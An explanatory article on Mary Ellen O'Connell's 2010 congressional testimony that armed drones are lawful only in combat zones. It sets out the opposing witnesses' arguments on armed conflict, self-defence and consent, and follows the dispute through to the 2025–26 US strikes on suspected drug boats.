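# Mary Ellen O'Connell's 2010 testimony to Congress on the legality of drone strikes

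## The hearing, the witnesses and the law they argued over

On 28 April 2010 Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at the University of Notre Dame, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that armed drones are lawful only in combat zones, the areas where the fighting in an armed conflict takes place. She argued that most US drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia were outside such zones and so broke international law.

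Combat drones are remotely piloted aircraft that carry missiles or bombs. The crew can be on another continent, but a person still decides when to fire. In *Lawful Use of Combat Drones*, her written statement to the subcommittee, O'Connell (2010) traced the first American use to the war in Afghanistan that began on 7 October 2001. In November 2002 the CIA used a drone to attack a vehicle in Yemen, killing all six people inside.

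By the spring of 2010 such strikes had become frequent. CNN's report on the hearing counted 45 in George W. Bush's eight years as president, 51 in 2009 after Barack Obama took office, and 29 so far in 2010, all in North or South Waziristan, on Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. The human rights lawyer Joanne Mariner previewed the hearing the day before in *Questions for the Obama Administration on its Drone Warfare Program* (Mariner 2010). Her article cites a New America Foundation study that counted 53 strikes in 2009, and it gives the same 45 for the Bush years. By either count, there were more strikes in Obama's first year than in Bush's two terms. US officials normally did not comment on strikes, so outsiders did the counting, and small differences were to be expected.

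The CIA, a civilian agency, ran the campaign in Pakistan. The US government did not officially acknowledge it, but the agency's director, Leon Panetta, had said publicly in May 2009 that drone strikes were "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership. In *Drone Warfare and UAVs in House Subcommittee Hearing* (2010), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, the law professor Kenneth Anderson called the Pakistan programme a matter of "official denial, not secret". The denial mattered legally as well as politically, because a government cannot easily defend the legality of a programme it will not acknowledge.

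The Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, chaired by the Massachusetts Democrat John Tierney, held the first of two hearings on 23 March 2010. It covered robotics, export controls and the cost of buying unmanned aircraft. Tierney opened with video clips, starting with a household robot and a cat and ending with an army drone attacking fighters in Iraq. In the transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rise of the Drones* (2011), he says the military had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and more than 7,000 by 2010, including small surveillance craft as well as armed ones. He also asked whether the lawful fighter in an unmanned war is the Air Force pilot in Nevada or the contractor servicing the aircraft in Afghanistan. Anderson (2010), in *Rise of the Drones*, was the only witness to make the law his main subject. He pressed the administration to state publicly why it thought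 the strikes were legal, and to make sure that its reasons covered the CIA.

### Koh's speech

The administration did offer reasons two days later, on 25 March, when Harold Koh spoke to the American Society of International Law. Koh was the Legal Adviser to the State Department and the government's most senior international lawyer. Anderson later said that the reasons had long been in preparation and were not a reply to him. Anthony Dworkin's *Obama Administration Announces Legal Basis for Drone Attacks* (2010), written for the Crimes of War website, described the speech as the administration's first legal defence of its drone policy.

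Koh said it was the administration's "considered view" that US targeting, including drone strikes, complied with all applicable law, according to the text of the speech on file at Air Force Magazine. He said the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and could use force consistent with its right of self-defence. In US domestic law, he relied on the authorisation for the use of military force that Congress passed in 2001. He said the decision to strike a particular person in a particular place would depend on the circumstances, including how imminent the threat was, the sovereignty of the other states involved, and whether those states were willing and able to deal with the threat themselves.

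Koh then answered four objections. The first was that an army may not single out a named leader. He replied that members of an enemy armed group are lawful targets, and recalled that American airmen in the Second World War had tracked and shot down the plane carrying the architect of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The second objection was to the use of drones at all, and he said that the rules on targeting do not depend on the type of weapon. Third, some critics called the strikes extrajudicial killings because the dead had no hearing. Koh answered that a state in an armed conflict "or in legitimate self-defense" owes its targets no legal process. The last objection was that the strikes violated the US ban on assassination, which he said does not cover precise attacks on enemy leaders in those circumstances.

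Koh left much open. He said he was not giving a detailed legal opinion, and he did not name the CIA in his defence of the strikes. Mariner could not tell whether the "or" in his third answer meant that the United States might kill in self-defence where there was no armed conflict, or only that it was fighting its armed conflict in self-defence. But *Drones II*, Anderson's (2010) written testimony for the April hearing, treats armed conflict and self-defence as separate grounds and praises Koh for distinguishing them.

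### The witnesses

The second hearing, on Wednesday 28 April, dealt only with law. It ran from 10:00 to 11:45 a.m. in the Rayburn House Office Building. In the official transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rise of the Drones II* (2011), Tierney opens by warning that he does not expect final answers and that the American reading of the rules will set an example for other countries. Each witness had about five minutes to speak, and then members asked questions. Anderson later noted that the subcommittee had called the hearing at very short notice and that he and the others had written in haste. O'Connell's statement is six pages long and draws on five of her own longer pieces, so some steps in it are brief.

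Four law professors gave evidence under oath:

- Anderson, of American University, had earlier directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch. The Republican minority had called him in March and the Democratic majority called him in April, which drew a joke from the senior Republican, Jeff Flake, who hoped his party would follow the same path.
- O'Connell then chaired the Use of Force Committee of the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers. The committee had reported in 2008 on what counts as an armed conflict.
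- David Glazier, of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, had spent 21 years as a US Navy surface warfare officer and had commanded a ship.
- William Banks directed Syracuse University's Institute for National Security and Counterterrorism, and spoke mainly about the American statutes that govern the CIA.

A fifth professor, Michael Lewis of Ohio Northern University, did not appear but sent a written submission, Lewis (2010), in *Drones II*. He had flown in F-14s as a Navy flight officer and had planned strikes. He wrote after reviewing what the others had said, so he could answer O'Connell, but she could not answer him at the hearing. The House Oversight Committee's web page, *Rise of the Drones II* (2010), lists him as a witness, though the transcript has only the other four. The page also gives Anderson's first name as "Keith". The American Civil Liberties Union also sent a written statement,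 and told Obama in a public letter that day that the killing programme was illegal.

### Three questions about one strike

The professors often seemed to be answering different questions, and a case from Banks (2010), *Testimony of William C. Banks*, helps to separate them. On 5 August 2009, someone at CIA headquarters in Virginia, piloting a Predator drone over Pakistan, fired two missiles at Baitullah Mehsud, the commander of the Pakistani Taliban. Mehsud was lying on the roof of his father-in-law's house, apparently on an intravenous drip for diabetes or a kidney condition. The missiles killed him, his wife, his uncle, his in-laws and eight other people, some of them bodyguards. Mehsud had long waged a violent campaign against the Pakistani state, and Banks adds that he had been implicated in attacks on US forces in Afghanistan.

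This was a targeted killing, which is a state's deliberate killing of a chosen individual who is not in its custody. The term applies whether or not the killing is lawful.

One question is whether the United States could use force in Pakistan at all. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force on each other's territory, with few exceptions. The best known is self-defence, a state's right to use force in response to an armed attack or, on some views, an imminent one. Consent from the host state's government can also make a strike permissible. Without consent, a state may invoke the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which it may strike a group on another state's territory if that state will not or cannot stop the threat itself. A lawyer assessing the Mehsud strike would therefore ask what Pakistan had agreed to, what attacks on Americans Mehsud had led or was about to lead, and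 whether Pakistan could have dealt with him alone. The witnesses disagreed about the scope of consent and self-defence, and about the "unwilling or unable" doctrine itself.

Even if Pakistan had asked for the strike, it would still matter whether the rules of war or the rules for police governed the killing. That depends on whether there was an armed conflict, meaning fighting that meets the legal threshold for the law of war to apply. Between the armed forces of two states, any fighting is enough, as Anderson explains in a note to his testimony. Between a state and a non-state group such as the Taliban, the threshold is higher, and requires organised groups and intense fighting. O'Connell adds a geographical limit. In her view, the right to kill as in war exists only in the combat zone, which she also calls the "battlefield". One of the main disputes that morning was whether the law contains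 any such limit.

If there was an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict applies. This law, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, governs who and what may be attacked in war, and how. It protects civilians from attack, except while they are directly participating in hostilities. On its own, that rule would let a man who farms by day and fights by night regain his protection every morning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addressed this problem in 2009 guidance, under which a person with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting fighting role in an armed group, is a lawful target for as long as he holds that role. Lewis includes bomb makers, planners and leaders in this category, along with armed fighters. On that reading, Mehsud, as a commander, could be attacked without warning, even at home on a roof.

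The harm to people around him is a separate problem. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. His wife's death does not by itself make the strike unlawful. Under this rule, its legality depends on how much civilian harm the CIA expected when it fired and how much it expected to gain militarily by killing him.

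The result would be very different under law enforcement rules, which allow lethal force only as a last resort to save life and normally require a warning. O'Connell quotes the UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms, which allow intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Killing a man on a drip, with no weapon in hand, would be lawful only if he posed a threat to someone's life that nothing short of killing him could stop. A drone crew cannot call on him to surrender, and police making an arrest could not normally use a missile that destroys a house.

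The rules for war and the rules for policing both require "necessity", but the word means something different in each, and much of the argument at the hearing depends on which meaning the speaker intends. Military necessity requires that force serve a legitimate military aim, and killing an enemy commander usually does, whatever he is doing at the time. Under the police rule, an officer may shoot to kill only if someone will die or suffer grave injury unless the officer fires immediately. The Mehsud strike could easily satisfy the military rule and fail the police one.

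The remaining question is whether the person in Virginia who fired the missiles is criminally liable. In ordinary criminal law, deliberately killing a man and his family is murder. Members of a state's armed forces are protected from that charge by the combatant's privilege, which gives them immunity from ordinary criminal law for lawful acts of war. An Air Force pilot who lawfully fired the same missiles in an armed conflict would have the privilege. A CIA officer is a civilian, and the witnesses disagreed about what follows from that, including whether the officer could be prosecuted abroad. The privilege also requires an armed conflict, because without one there are no acts of war for it to cover.

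Almost any combination of answers is possible. Pakistan might have consented to a strike that the police rules forbade. Mehsud might have been a lawful target in war, and the person who killed him might still have had no immunity. This helps explain several exchanges at the hearing, since a witness who said that a strike was lawful had often answered one question and left another open.

### What nobody disputed

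Tierney looked for common ground by stating propositions and watching for any witness to shake their head. He had the most success with the simplest case, the US military's use of drones in Afghanistan. He raised it early in the questioning and again near the end, and nobody on the panel objected either time.

O'Connell had already agreed in writing that the United States was using drones lawfully in the fighting in Afghanistan. She added that they could spare civilians better than high-altitude bombing or long-range artillery, because their cameras show the crew who is near the target. She would have preferred them to aeroplanes in the coming battle for Kandahar. Glazier also thought their precision was a reason to prefer them to many older weapons, and Anderson said that for the military a drone was a weapons platform like any other. Lewis, the former airman, offered the rule of thumb that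 a drone strike is legal if a strike by a helicopter or an F-16 would be.

O'Connell's argument depends on that rule applying in the other direction too. She objected to the use of missiles and bombs in places where she thought only police force was lawful, so an F-16 with a pilot on board would be no more lawful there than a Predator.

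## O'Connell's claim that armed drones belong only where there is armed fighting

O'Connell's case depends on what a drone fires and on what is happening in the place where it fires. Her written statement does not number its steps, but the main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Police may kill on purpose only to protect life, and should normally give a warning first. Nobody can meet those conditions with a missile or a bomb.
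2. Killing without warning is lawful only in an armed conflict, and even then only in the zone where the fighting takes place.
3. An armed conflict is a fact. It exists where organised armed groups are fighting each other intensely, whatever a government declares.
4. Terrorist attacks are crimes, however many people they kill, and do not amount to fighting of that kind.
5. The United States therefore breaks the law when it fires missiles from drones where there is no armed conflict, or where there is one but the United States has no part in it.

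O'Connell takes the police rules from the UN's 1990 principles on firearms. Under these, an officer may fire at a person in self-defence or defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to stop someone who poses such a danger and is resisting arrest or escaping. Milder means must always be insufficient, and the stricter test for intentional killing also applies. In *The International Law of Drones*, a briefing for the American Society of International Law that November, O'Connell (2010) wrote that police could use drones only for surveillance until drones carried rifles, side arms or other weapons suitable for police work.

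None of the other professors defended missiles as police weapons. Anderson and Banks treated self-defence as a separate ground for killing, so they objected that police rules are not the only alternative to the law of armed conflict.

The test in the third premise comes from the August 2008 initial report of O'Connell's International Law Association committee, which found "evidence of at least two characteristics" in all armed conflicts, organisation and intensity. Afghanistan met the test easily, since tens of thousands of American troops faced a well-organised opponent that could hold territory. O'Connell contrasted this with the United States and other countries where al-Qaeda was a threat. There, nobody had declared martial law, the ordinary courts were trying terrorism suspects, and the police used lethal force only when they had to.

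O'Connell cited three authorities for treating terrorism as crime. Christopher Greenwood, the British judge on the International Court of Justice, had written that there was no legal basis for speaking of a war on al-Qaeda, which was "merely a band of criminals". When the United Kingdom joined a 1977 treaty on the law of war, it formally stated that "armed conflict" does not cover ordinary crimes, including acts of terrorism. In 1987, President Ronald Reagan opposed granting "combatant status to irregular forces" that did not meet the traditional requirements, because doing so would endanger the civilians they hide among. O'Connell added that governments have always tried to keep their enemies from looking like equals, and that calling terrorists combatants puts them in the same category as American soldiers.

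These authorities bear on different steps of the argument. Greenwood and the British statement address whether a war with terrorists can exist. Reagan objected to giving irregular fighters a privileged status, which is a separate question from whether an army may attack them.

The Association's test also does not establish O'Connell's conclusion. Organised groups and intense fighting show whether an armed conflict exists, but not how far from the fighting the law of armed conflict applies. O'Connell wrote that fighting takes place "within limited zones" and that killing enemy fighters is permissible only there, but she cited no source for either statement. At the hearing, she derived the limit from necessity. She said that the nature of a battlefield makes killing necessary there, while anywhere else the necessity must be immediate, as it is for police. Most of her disagreement with Glazier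 and Lewis was about this limit.

### The strike in Yemen, 3 November 2002

O'Connell's main example was the first known American drone strike away from the fighting in Afghanistan. CIA agents based in Djibouti fired laser-guided Hellfire missiles at a passenger vehicle in a thinly populated part of Yemen. Banks (2010) identified the target as Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom officials described as al-Qaeda's senior man in Yemen. He was a suspect in the October 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*, which killed 17 American sailors, and American officials had been tracking him for months. The strike also killed five other men, including Kamal Derwish, an American citizen who had grown up near Buffalo, New York. According to FBI intelligence, Derwish recruited American Muslims for al-Qaeda's training camps.

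On O'Connell's premises, the strike on al-Harethi was clearly unlawful. Yemen was not using military force anywhere on its territory at the time, so there was no armed fighting there and police rules applied. As far as the public record shows, the six men driving through a remote area were not about to kill anyone. Al-Harethi's suspected part in the *Cole* bombing would have been a reason to arrest him. Yemen had apparently given tacit consent, but in her view a government cannot authorise military force it would have no right to use itself.

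O'Connell supported this claim with two pieces of evidence, and made both sound stronger in speech than in writing. The Air Force operated all American drones in 2002. In her written statement, she said that the Air Force "raised concerns" about attacking where there was no armed conflict, and that the CIA carried out the killing. In the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, she said that the Air Force "refused" to do it. The written version is safer to rely on. Doubts among military lawyers would help her case, but a refusal would be much better evidence that the Air Force had reached her conclusion.

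The other piece of evidence was a report that the UN Commission on Human Rights received in January 2003, in which the special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, an independent expert, called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". O'Connell told the subcommittee that this was what "the United Nations said". It was a rapporteur's finding, which carries weight but, unlike a court judgment, is not binding. The United States rejected it. *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (O'Connell, 2010), a longer paper from July 2010, quotes the American response that the law of armed conflict governed the strike and that the Commission had no mandate to examine it.

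Banks agreed with O'Connell about the facts in Yemen and went further. He wrote that even in 2010 there was no armed conflict there, because there had been no sustained fighting over a significant period. O'Connell accepted that by then Yemen was using military force against two insurgencies. But Banks thought that the law of self-defence might permit strikes in Yemen, and that a positively identified al-Qaeda operative was a lawful target.

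### Pakistan before and after May 2009

O'Connell said that there had been no armed conflict in Pakistan "for much of the period" in which the United States had used drones there. American strikes began in 2004, and by her account Pakistan started to use major military force against militants only in May 2009, in Buner. Strikes before that date failed her test, regardless of where they landed or what Pakistan's government had agreed to.

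After that date Pakistan was engaged in an armed conflict, which the United States could join only by invitation and, as O'Connell told the subcommittee, "in pursuit of their aims". She said that the United States had coordinated some strikes with Pakistan's campaign but not others, and that some had apparently hit groups allied with the Pakistani government. In her July paper she added that many strikes were in areas where the government had been trying to prevent an armed conflict by other means, and that it had not asked for American drones in Buner. So she did not consider a strike lawful just because there was heavy fighting somewhere in Pakistan.

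Banks's dates were close to O'Connell's. He wrote that until some time in 2009, conditions in the border region "did not likely rise to the level of an armed conflict". He attributed the change to the Pakistani army's campaign and the growing number of American drone strikes. O'Connell would find the second reason hard to accept, because if a state's own strikes count towards the intensity of the fighting, it can begin with strikes that fail the test and continue until later ones pass. She avoids this problem by asking whose conflict it is, but the Association's test does not include that question.

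### Whether the limit exists

Glazier accepted that the law of war applies only in an armed conflict but thought the United States was already in one with al-Qaeda. Other countries had recognised the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an armed attack, and Congress had authorised force in response. "Battlefield", he said, "is a descriptive term and not a legal term", and enemy fighters "are essentially legitimately targetable anywhere". In his view, strikes in other countries were limited by the law of neutrality, which protects states that are not in the war. A neutral state could lose that protection by consenting to a strike or by letting the enemy use its territory. He cited the American operation in Cambodia during the Vietnam War as a precedent.

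Glazier's position was narrower in practice than "anywhere" suggests. He said later in the hearing that a strike in a neutral country also requires an imminent threat. When Tierney asked about an al-Qaeda fighter who had moved from Afghanistan through Pakistan to Yemen, Glazier said that even the military could not strike him there without intelligence that he was about to do harm. Glazier and O'Connell might therefore agree about many actual strikes. They would still disagree about a man in Yemen who was about to order an attack, because Glazier would allow the military to kill him with a missile.

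O'Connell answered that international law "clearly has a definition" of both armed conflict and the battlefield, and cited her committee's 2008 report. This works only in part as a reply to Glazier. The report supports her claim that Congress cannot create an armed conflict by voting for one, but the definition she took from it does not mention the battlefield.

Her better argument was about consistency. She asked why, if the United States was in a worldwide armed conflict and could kill al-Qaeda members without warning wherever they were, it could not do so at home, or in Britain or Germany. Britain, Spain, Indonesia and Kenya had all suffered al-Qaeda attacks, but none claimed to be fighting a worldwide war.

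Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether the Taliban, if they had the technology, could lawfully attack the drone operators in Nevada. Glazier said "Absolutely", since the operators were doing a combatant's job. O'Connell said no, because the United States was not the scene of an armed conflict. Glazier replied that under her view American forces could fire missiles from home and be immune from attack, which would be "wonderful for the U.S. military" but was not the law. He cited *Ex parte Quirin*, the Supreme Court's 1942 case on German saboteurs who landed in the United States. In his reading, the Court accepted that the saboteurs could lawfully have attacked American war industries if they had stayed in uniform.

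In this exchange, O'Connell conceded that her view on distant command centres was "not as clear" and was part of a growing trend in the law. She also conceded that Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, as states under attack, could have struck back on American soil. The limit therefore works differently in a war between states, a qualification missing from her written statement.

Lewis (2010) made a different objection, based on the purpose of the law of war. Under O'Connell's rule, he argued, an al-Qaeda planner whom American forces could attack at any time in Afghanistan would regain his immunity from attack by crossing a border and avoiding the police. Lewis thought the law should reward him for leaving a group that targets civilians, not for relocating. He called the geographic limit "tantamount to the creation of a safe haven", because al-Qaeda could gather its forces in Yemen or Sudan,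 out of reach of law enforcement, and choose when to attack New York, London or Bali.

Neither Lewis nor O'Connell had a treaty rule to support their position, and Lewis acknowledged that the law of war does not specifically address the geographic scope of conflicts. They therefore disagree partly about what to presume when the law has no specific rule. Lewis presumes that a lawful target remains one until he leaves his group, while O'Connell presumes that people are protected until there is fighting around them.

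Lewis also answered the worry about drone strikes in London or Paris. The British or French government would have to give permission, and a missile strike in a crowded city would be hard to make proportionate. These limits make such strikes very unlikely, but they give a person in London no protection of his own if his government agrees to the strike and he is somewhere isolated.

Lewis had the better argument on the status of terrorists. He denied that targeting al-Qaeda members gives them combatant status. A combatant must belong to an armed force with a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Al-Qaeda had no such system, so its members were civilians who had lost their protection by fighting. They could be both attacked and prosecuted for murder. Reagan's statement fits this position at least as well as O'Connell's, since Lewis did not want to give terrorists combatant status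 either. In her July paper, O'Connell called the militants fighting in Pakistan "unlawful combatants", using "combatant" for anyone who takes part in combat. But Lewis's point does not answer Greenwood, who denied that there could be a war with such a group at all.

Lewis summarised her less carefully, writing that she put the geographic limit of the armed conflict "within the borders of Afghanistan", while others included Iraq and the border areas of Pakistan. In her written statement, O'Connell accepted that there was armed conflict in Pakistan from May 2009 and discussed how the United States should behave when it joins Pakistan's battles at Pakistan's request. She also told the subcommittee that the United States was in an armed conflict in Iraq. Lewis's summary is therefore wrong about where she thought the law of war applied, though it is closer to her view of where the United States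 could fight al-Qaeda and the Taliban without joining another government's campaign.

Jeff Flake had already raised a similar case with O'Connell at the hearing, that of the "underwear bomber", who had trained in Yemen. He asked whether a strike would still be unjustified if the United States had known what the man was training for and Yemen had given blanket approval for a strike that was not part of its own armed conflict. "That is quite correct", she said. In her view, law enforcement works against terrorism, and she later cited the FBI's effective work with the Yemeni authorities after the *Cole* bombing.

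That reply depends on a government that can make arrests, and Lewis was worried about places without one. O'Connell discussed such places briefly in her two later papers. She wrote that where a state has failed, the law of countermeasures, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful response to another state's breach, might allow foreign police to cross the border. She thought the United States might have such a right in Somalia. This would reduce the safe haven without allowing missiles, but it would mean sending people to make dangerous arrests, which drones let a government avoid.

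### The argument after the hearing

The July paper kept the same structure and answered more opponents. One was Colonel Peter Cullen, who wanted new rules allowing the United States to use military force against terrorist suspects abroad, but accepted that only ordinary criminal law applied inside the United States. O'Connell asked how there could be a wider right to kill in other countries that were just as free of hostilities.

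The International Law Association adopted its *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* on 19 August 2010. In her November briefing, O'Connell described it as the work of eighteen experts from fifteen countries over five years, covering hundreds of violent situations since 1945. The report gives the American position after 11 September as the reason for the study. In it, the two characteristics from 2008 became "two essential minimum criteria" under customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding. This made it harder to argue that a government can create an armed conflict by declaring one. It did not settle the dispute with Glazier and Lewis, because the criteria concerned whether a conflict exists, not where a party to it may strike.

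The November briefing also qualified the rule that drones belong only on the battlefield. O'Connell wrote that battlefield weapons may be lawful before an armed conflict exists, for example when a state begins to defend itself against an armed attack or when the UN Security Council authorises force. Without such an exception, a state could not lawfully fire the first missile in its own defence.

Ryan Vogel, a Defense Department official writing in a personal capacity, gave a fuller statement of the American view in *Drone Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2010). He described Koh's position as amounting to "a global war against specific terrorists", subject to the case-by-case limits Koh had listed. He pointed out that the president, Congress and the courts had all treated the fight as an armed conflict. Their agreement is strong evidence of what the United States believes, but O'Connell's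 claim was about international law, which also depends on the practice of other states.

In a later article on the boundaries of the battlefield, Lewis argued that the law of neutrality should set the outer limits of a conflict with a non-state group, and that the test for whether a conflict exists should not determine where it extends. His position was close to what Glazier had told the subcommittee.

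The International Committee of the Red Cross has since taken a view between the two sides. It holds that the law of war applies throughout a country in armed conflict, including towns far from the fighting, and that a conflict can spill over into a neighbouring state. But it does not accept that the conflict extends to a distant, uninvolved country because a fighter goes there, and it holds that police rules should normally govern the use of force in such a country. On this view, O'Connell was right about Yemen in 2002 but defined combat zones too narrowly within Afghanistan. The strikes on Pakistan's side of the Afghan border are harder to classify because they might count as spillover.

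### The boat strikes since 2025

In a July 2010 paper, O'Connell responded to reports that the United States might use armed drones against Somali pirates. She objected that stopping pirates is law enforcement and that a drone cannot give a warning. In November she contrasted using drones this way with a rescue in April 2009, when Navy snipers shot three pirates who were holding an American captain hostage. The officer in charge had judged that the captain's life was in immediate danger. The Navy could act under police rules because it used rifles, and it could not have carried out the rescue with a missile.

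On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs, killing 11 people. The Trump administration said that they belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and called them "narco-terrorists". In *US obliteration of Caribbean boat was a clear violation*, written for The Conversation, O'Connell (2025) replied that gang membership would make no difference under the laws on the use of force. CERL, a University of Pennsylvania centre that she advises, reports in its summary, *U.S. strike on drug-transporting boat in Caribbean violated ‘right to life’*, that she based her argument on the right to life in peacetime, which a human rights treaty protects, and on American agreements with other countries on intercepting drugs. She had made the same argument about Yemen.

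The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. The Atlantic Council's *Was Trump's strike on an alleged Venezuelan drug boat legal?* applied the tests of organisation and intensity to the first strike, and concluded that an armed conflict would exist only if Tren de Aragua became better organised and its violence with the United States intensified. It also warned that further American operations could help bring about such a conflict, the same difficulty that Banks's account of Pakistan had raised.

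A lawyer could reject the boat strikes without accepting O'Connell's geographic limit. Glazier and Lewis started from an existing conflict with al-Qaeda, which had killed thousands of people in an attack on the United States, and argued about how far that conflict extended. The dispute over the drug boats is about whether an armed conflict exists at all. The widespread criticism of these strikes therefore supports her claim that armed conflict is a matter of fact, but it does little to show whether she was right about combat zones.

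By September 2026 the United States had reportedly attacked 68 vessels and killed at least 223 people, according to the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. CBS News' *Expert questions legality of U.S. strikes on alleged drug boats* (2026) gave a slightly higher death toll of 227. Saul (2026), in *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea*, concluded that the attacks were serial extrajudicial killings that neither self-defence nor the law of war justified. The International Bar Association's *US presidency* reported that legal challenges were under way by the middle of the year. On 1 December 2026 Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urged Congress to end the strikes through the annual defence authorisation act in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*.

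## Whether self-defence or consent can justify strikes elsewhere

Glazier and Lewis disagreed with O'Connell about how far an armed conflict extends. Anderson's objection would hold even if she were right about that. In a footnote to his annotated testimony, Anderson (2010) accepted a test for armed conflict close to hers, and agreed that without an armed conflict there are no combatants to target. But he thought self-defence was a third category of state force, separate from war and policing, and acknowledged that this directly contradicted O'Connell.

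Anderson added the footnote after the hearing, but he had already made the same claim in front of O'Connell. He argued that a strike in self-defence does not require an armed conflict and is not subject to the treaty rules for armed conflict. It must still meet the customary standards of necessity, distinction (attacking only legitimate targets) and proportionality. In his view, the state does not have to warn the target and may attack him because of the threat he poses, whether or not he is a combatant.

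Anderson preferred this to treating all the fighting with al-Qaeda, wherever it took place, as one armed conflict. His approach avoids O'Connell's question about why such a war would not also extend to Germany. But while distinction separates fighters from civilians in war, on his account there are no combatants outside an armed conflict. Only the threat a person poses then makes him a lawful target, so much depends on how serious and how close that threat has to be.

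### How close the threat must be

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers who think a state may also act just before an attack usually begin with the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River, killed an American and set the ship on fire. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

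Glazier treated the *Caroline* rule as binding on American strikes in countries outside the war. The case also helps Anderson in one respect, because it shows that the idea of self-defence against a private group on another state's territory is much older than drones. The rebels were not a state, and Britain complained that the United States had failed to stop them.

Anderson agreed that the threat had to be imminent but interpreted imminence loosely. He relied on "active self-defense", which he described as a long-standing American doctrine that allows a state to judge a threat from a person's past pattern of activity, without waiting until that person is about to act. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Anderson told Tierney that the past conduct of the person's group also counts.

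There is a practical case for this reading. Banks pointed out that a terrorist attack is usually over before anyone can repel it, and that nobody can strike back at a suicide bomber. A government that waited for Webster's "no moment for deliberation" might wait too long. But on Anderson's reading, a man sitting in a house in Yemen could remain a lawful target for years, because his record stays the same. That is very close to the power to kill enemy fighters at any time, which a state normally has only in an armed conflict.

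Bernstorff (2016) restated the classic doctrine that self-defence against expected attacks requires them to be imminent and sufficiently concrete. He added that a strike without the local government's consent violates that state's sovereignty even if it meets the requirements of self-defence. Anderson also thought such a strike violated sovereignty, but that self-defence excused it.

### What American law can authorise

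Banks traced the CIA's authority to the National Security Act of 1947, which allows it to perform "other functions and duties related to intelligence" when the president or the National Security Council directs it to. He wrote that by the 1970s the practice under this clause included targeted killing. Since 1974, the president has had to approve each covert operation in a written "finding" and report it to selected members of Congress. Bush signed a broad finding soon after 11 September, and apparently widened it in 2006 to cover targets beyond Osama bin Laden's circle and outside Afghanistan.

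Banks also cited the president's constitutional power to repel sudden attacks and Congress's 2001 authorisation, which permits "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the 11 September attacks, with no limit of time or place.

These authorities help to show that the president acted within his powers. They are not a defence to a complaint from Yemen or Pakistan, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law. If it could, any parliament could authorise strikes on the United States. Besides American law, Banks cited the customary right of self-defence, but he admitted that striking in a terrorist sanctuary "complicates the international legal issues". He wanted Congress to decide how far the United States should need the host state's consent.

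### Self-defence against whom?

O'Connell agreed that the attacks of 11 September gave the United States a right of self-defence, but denied that this right applied wherever al-Qaeda members went. In her view, a state may use force in self-defence only on the territory of a state legally responsible for the attack. In 2001 that was Afghanistan, which had supported al-Qaeda. In her July 2010 paper, she added that most terrorist attacks end quickly, whereas Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990 was a continuing wrong that force could end. She thought that force used long after an attack was unlawful reprisal.

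At the hearing she said that "a series of cases" from the International Court of Justice barred strikes into Pakistan against low-level activity at the Afghan border. She did not name them, but her July paper relies on four:

- *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986): low-level shipments of weapons to rebels are not an armed attack, and neither is a mere frontier incident.
- *Oil Platforms* (2003): a series of incidents that the United States blamed on Iran did not amount to an armed attack, even taken together.
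- The advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory (2004): O'Connell cites this for the link between self-defence and a responsible state, and for a state's freedom to build defences on its own land.
- *Congo v. Uganda* (2005): Uganda broke the law by attacking in Congo after years of raids by rebels based there. Congo did not control the rebels, and its failure to stop them did not amount to tolerating them.

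The Congo case is a serious obstacle to the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, because Congo was plainly unable to stop the raids. But O'Connell acknowledged that the Court left open what a state may do about large-scale attacks by irregular forces. By her account, the raids on Uganda killed dozens of people, while the attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000. She predicted that the Court would assess a state's responsibility differently after attacks on that scale, since they would suggest that its government had either consented or lost control of the territory. This prediction brings her closer to Anderson than she was at the hearing, because a government that has lost control of territory is unable to police it.

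The opinion on the wall also supports her less than her citation suggests. She cited a separate opinion by Judge Rosalyn Higgins, who reluctantly accepted the Court's rule but noted that nothing in Article 51 limits self-defence to attacks by states.

Her own example of lawful self-defence, Afghanistan, raises a further difficulty for her argument. The Taliban government sheltered al-Qaeda, but nobody showed that it had directed the attacks. If sheltering the group made Afghanistan responsible, then another state that knowingly sheltered it might be responsible too, and knowingly sheltering a group is much of what "unwilling" means. Her argument is stronger for a state that is trying but failing to stop the group.

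She also disputed the facts, saying that the United States did not officially regard Pakistan or Yemen as unwilling or unable. Treating them that way, she said, would undermine governments that the United States needed to be strong.

O'Connell used the Mexican border to show how the doctrine would look if it were applied to the United States. Mexico had complained that the United States could not stop "narcoterrorists" from crossing the border with weapons. She asked whether Americans should let Mexican forces use drones to attack hotels in Arizona where they thought these people were hiding, and answered "Absolutely not".

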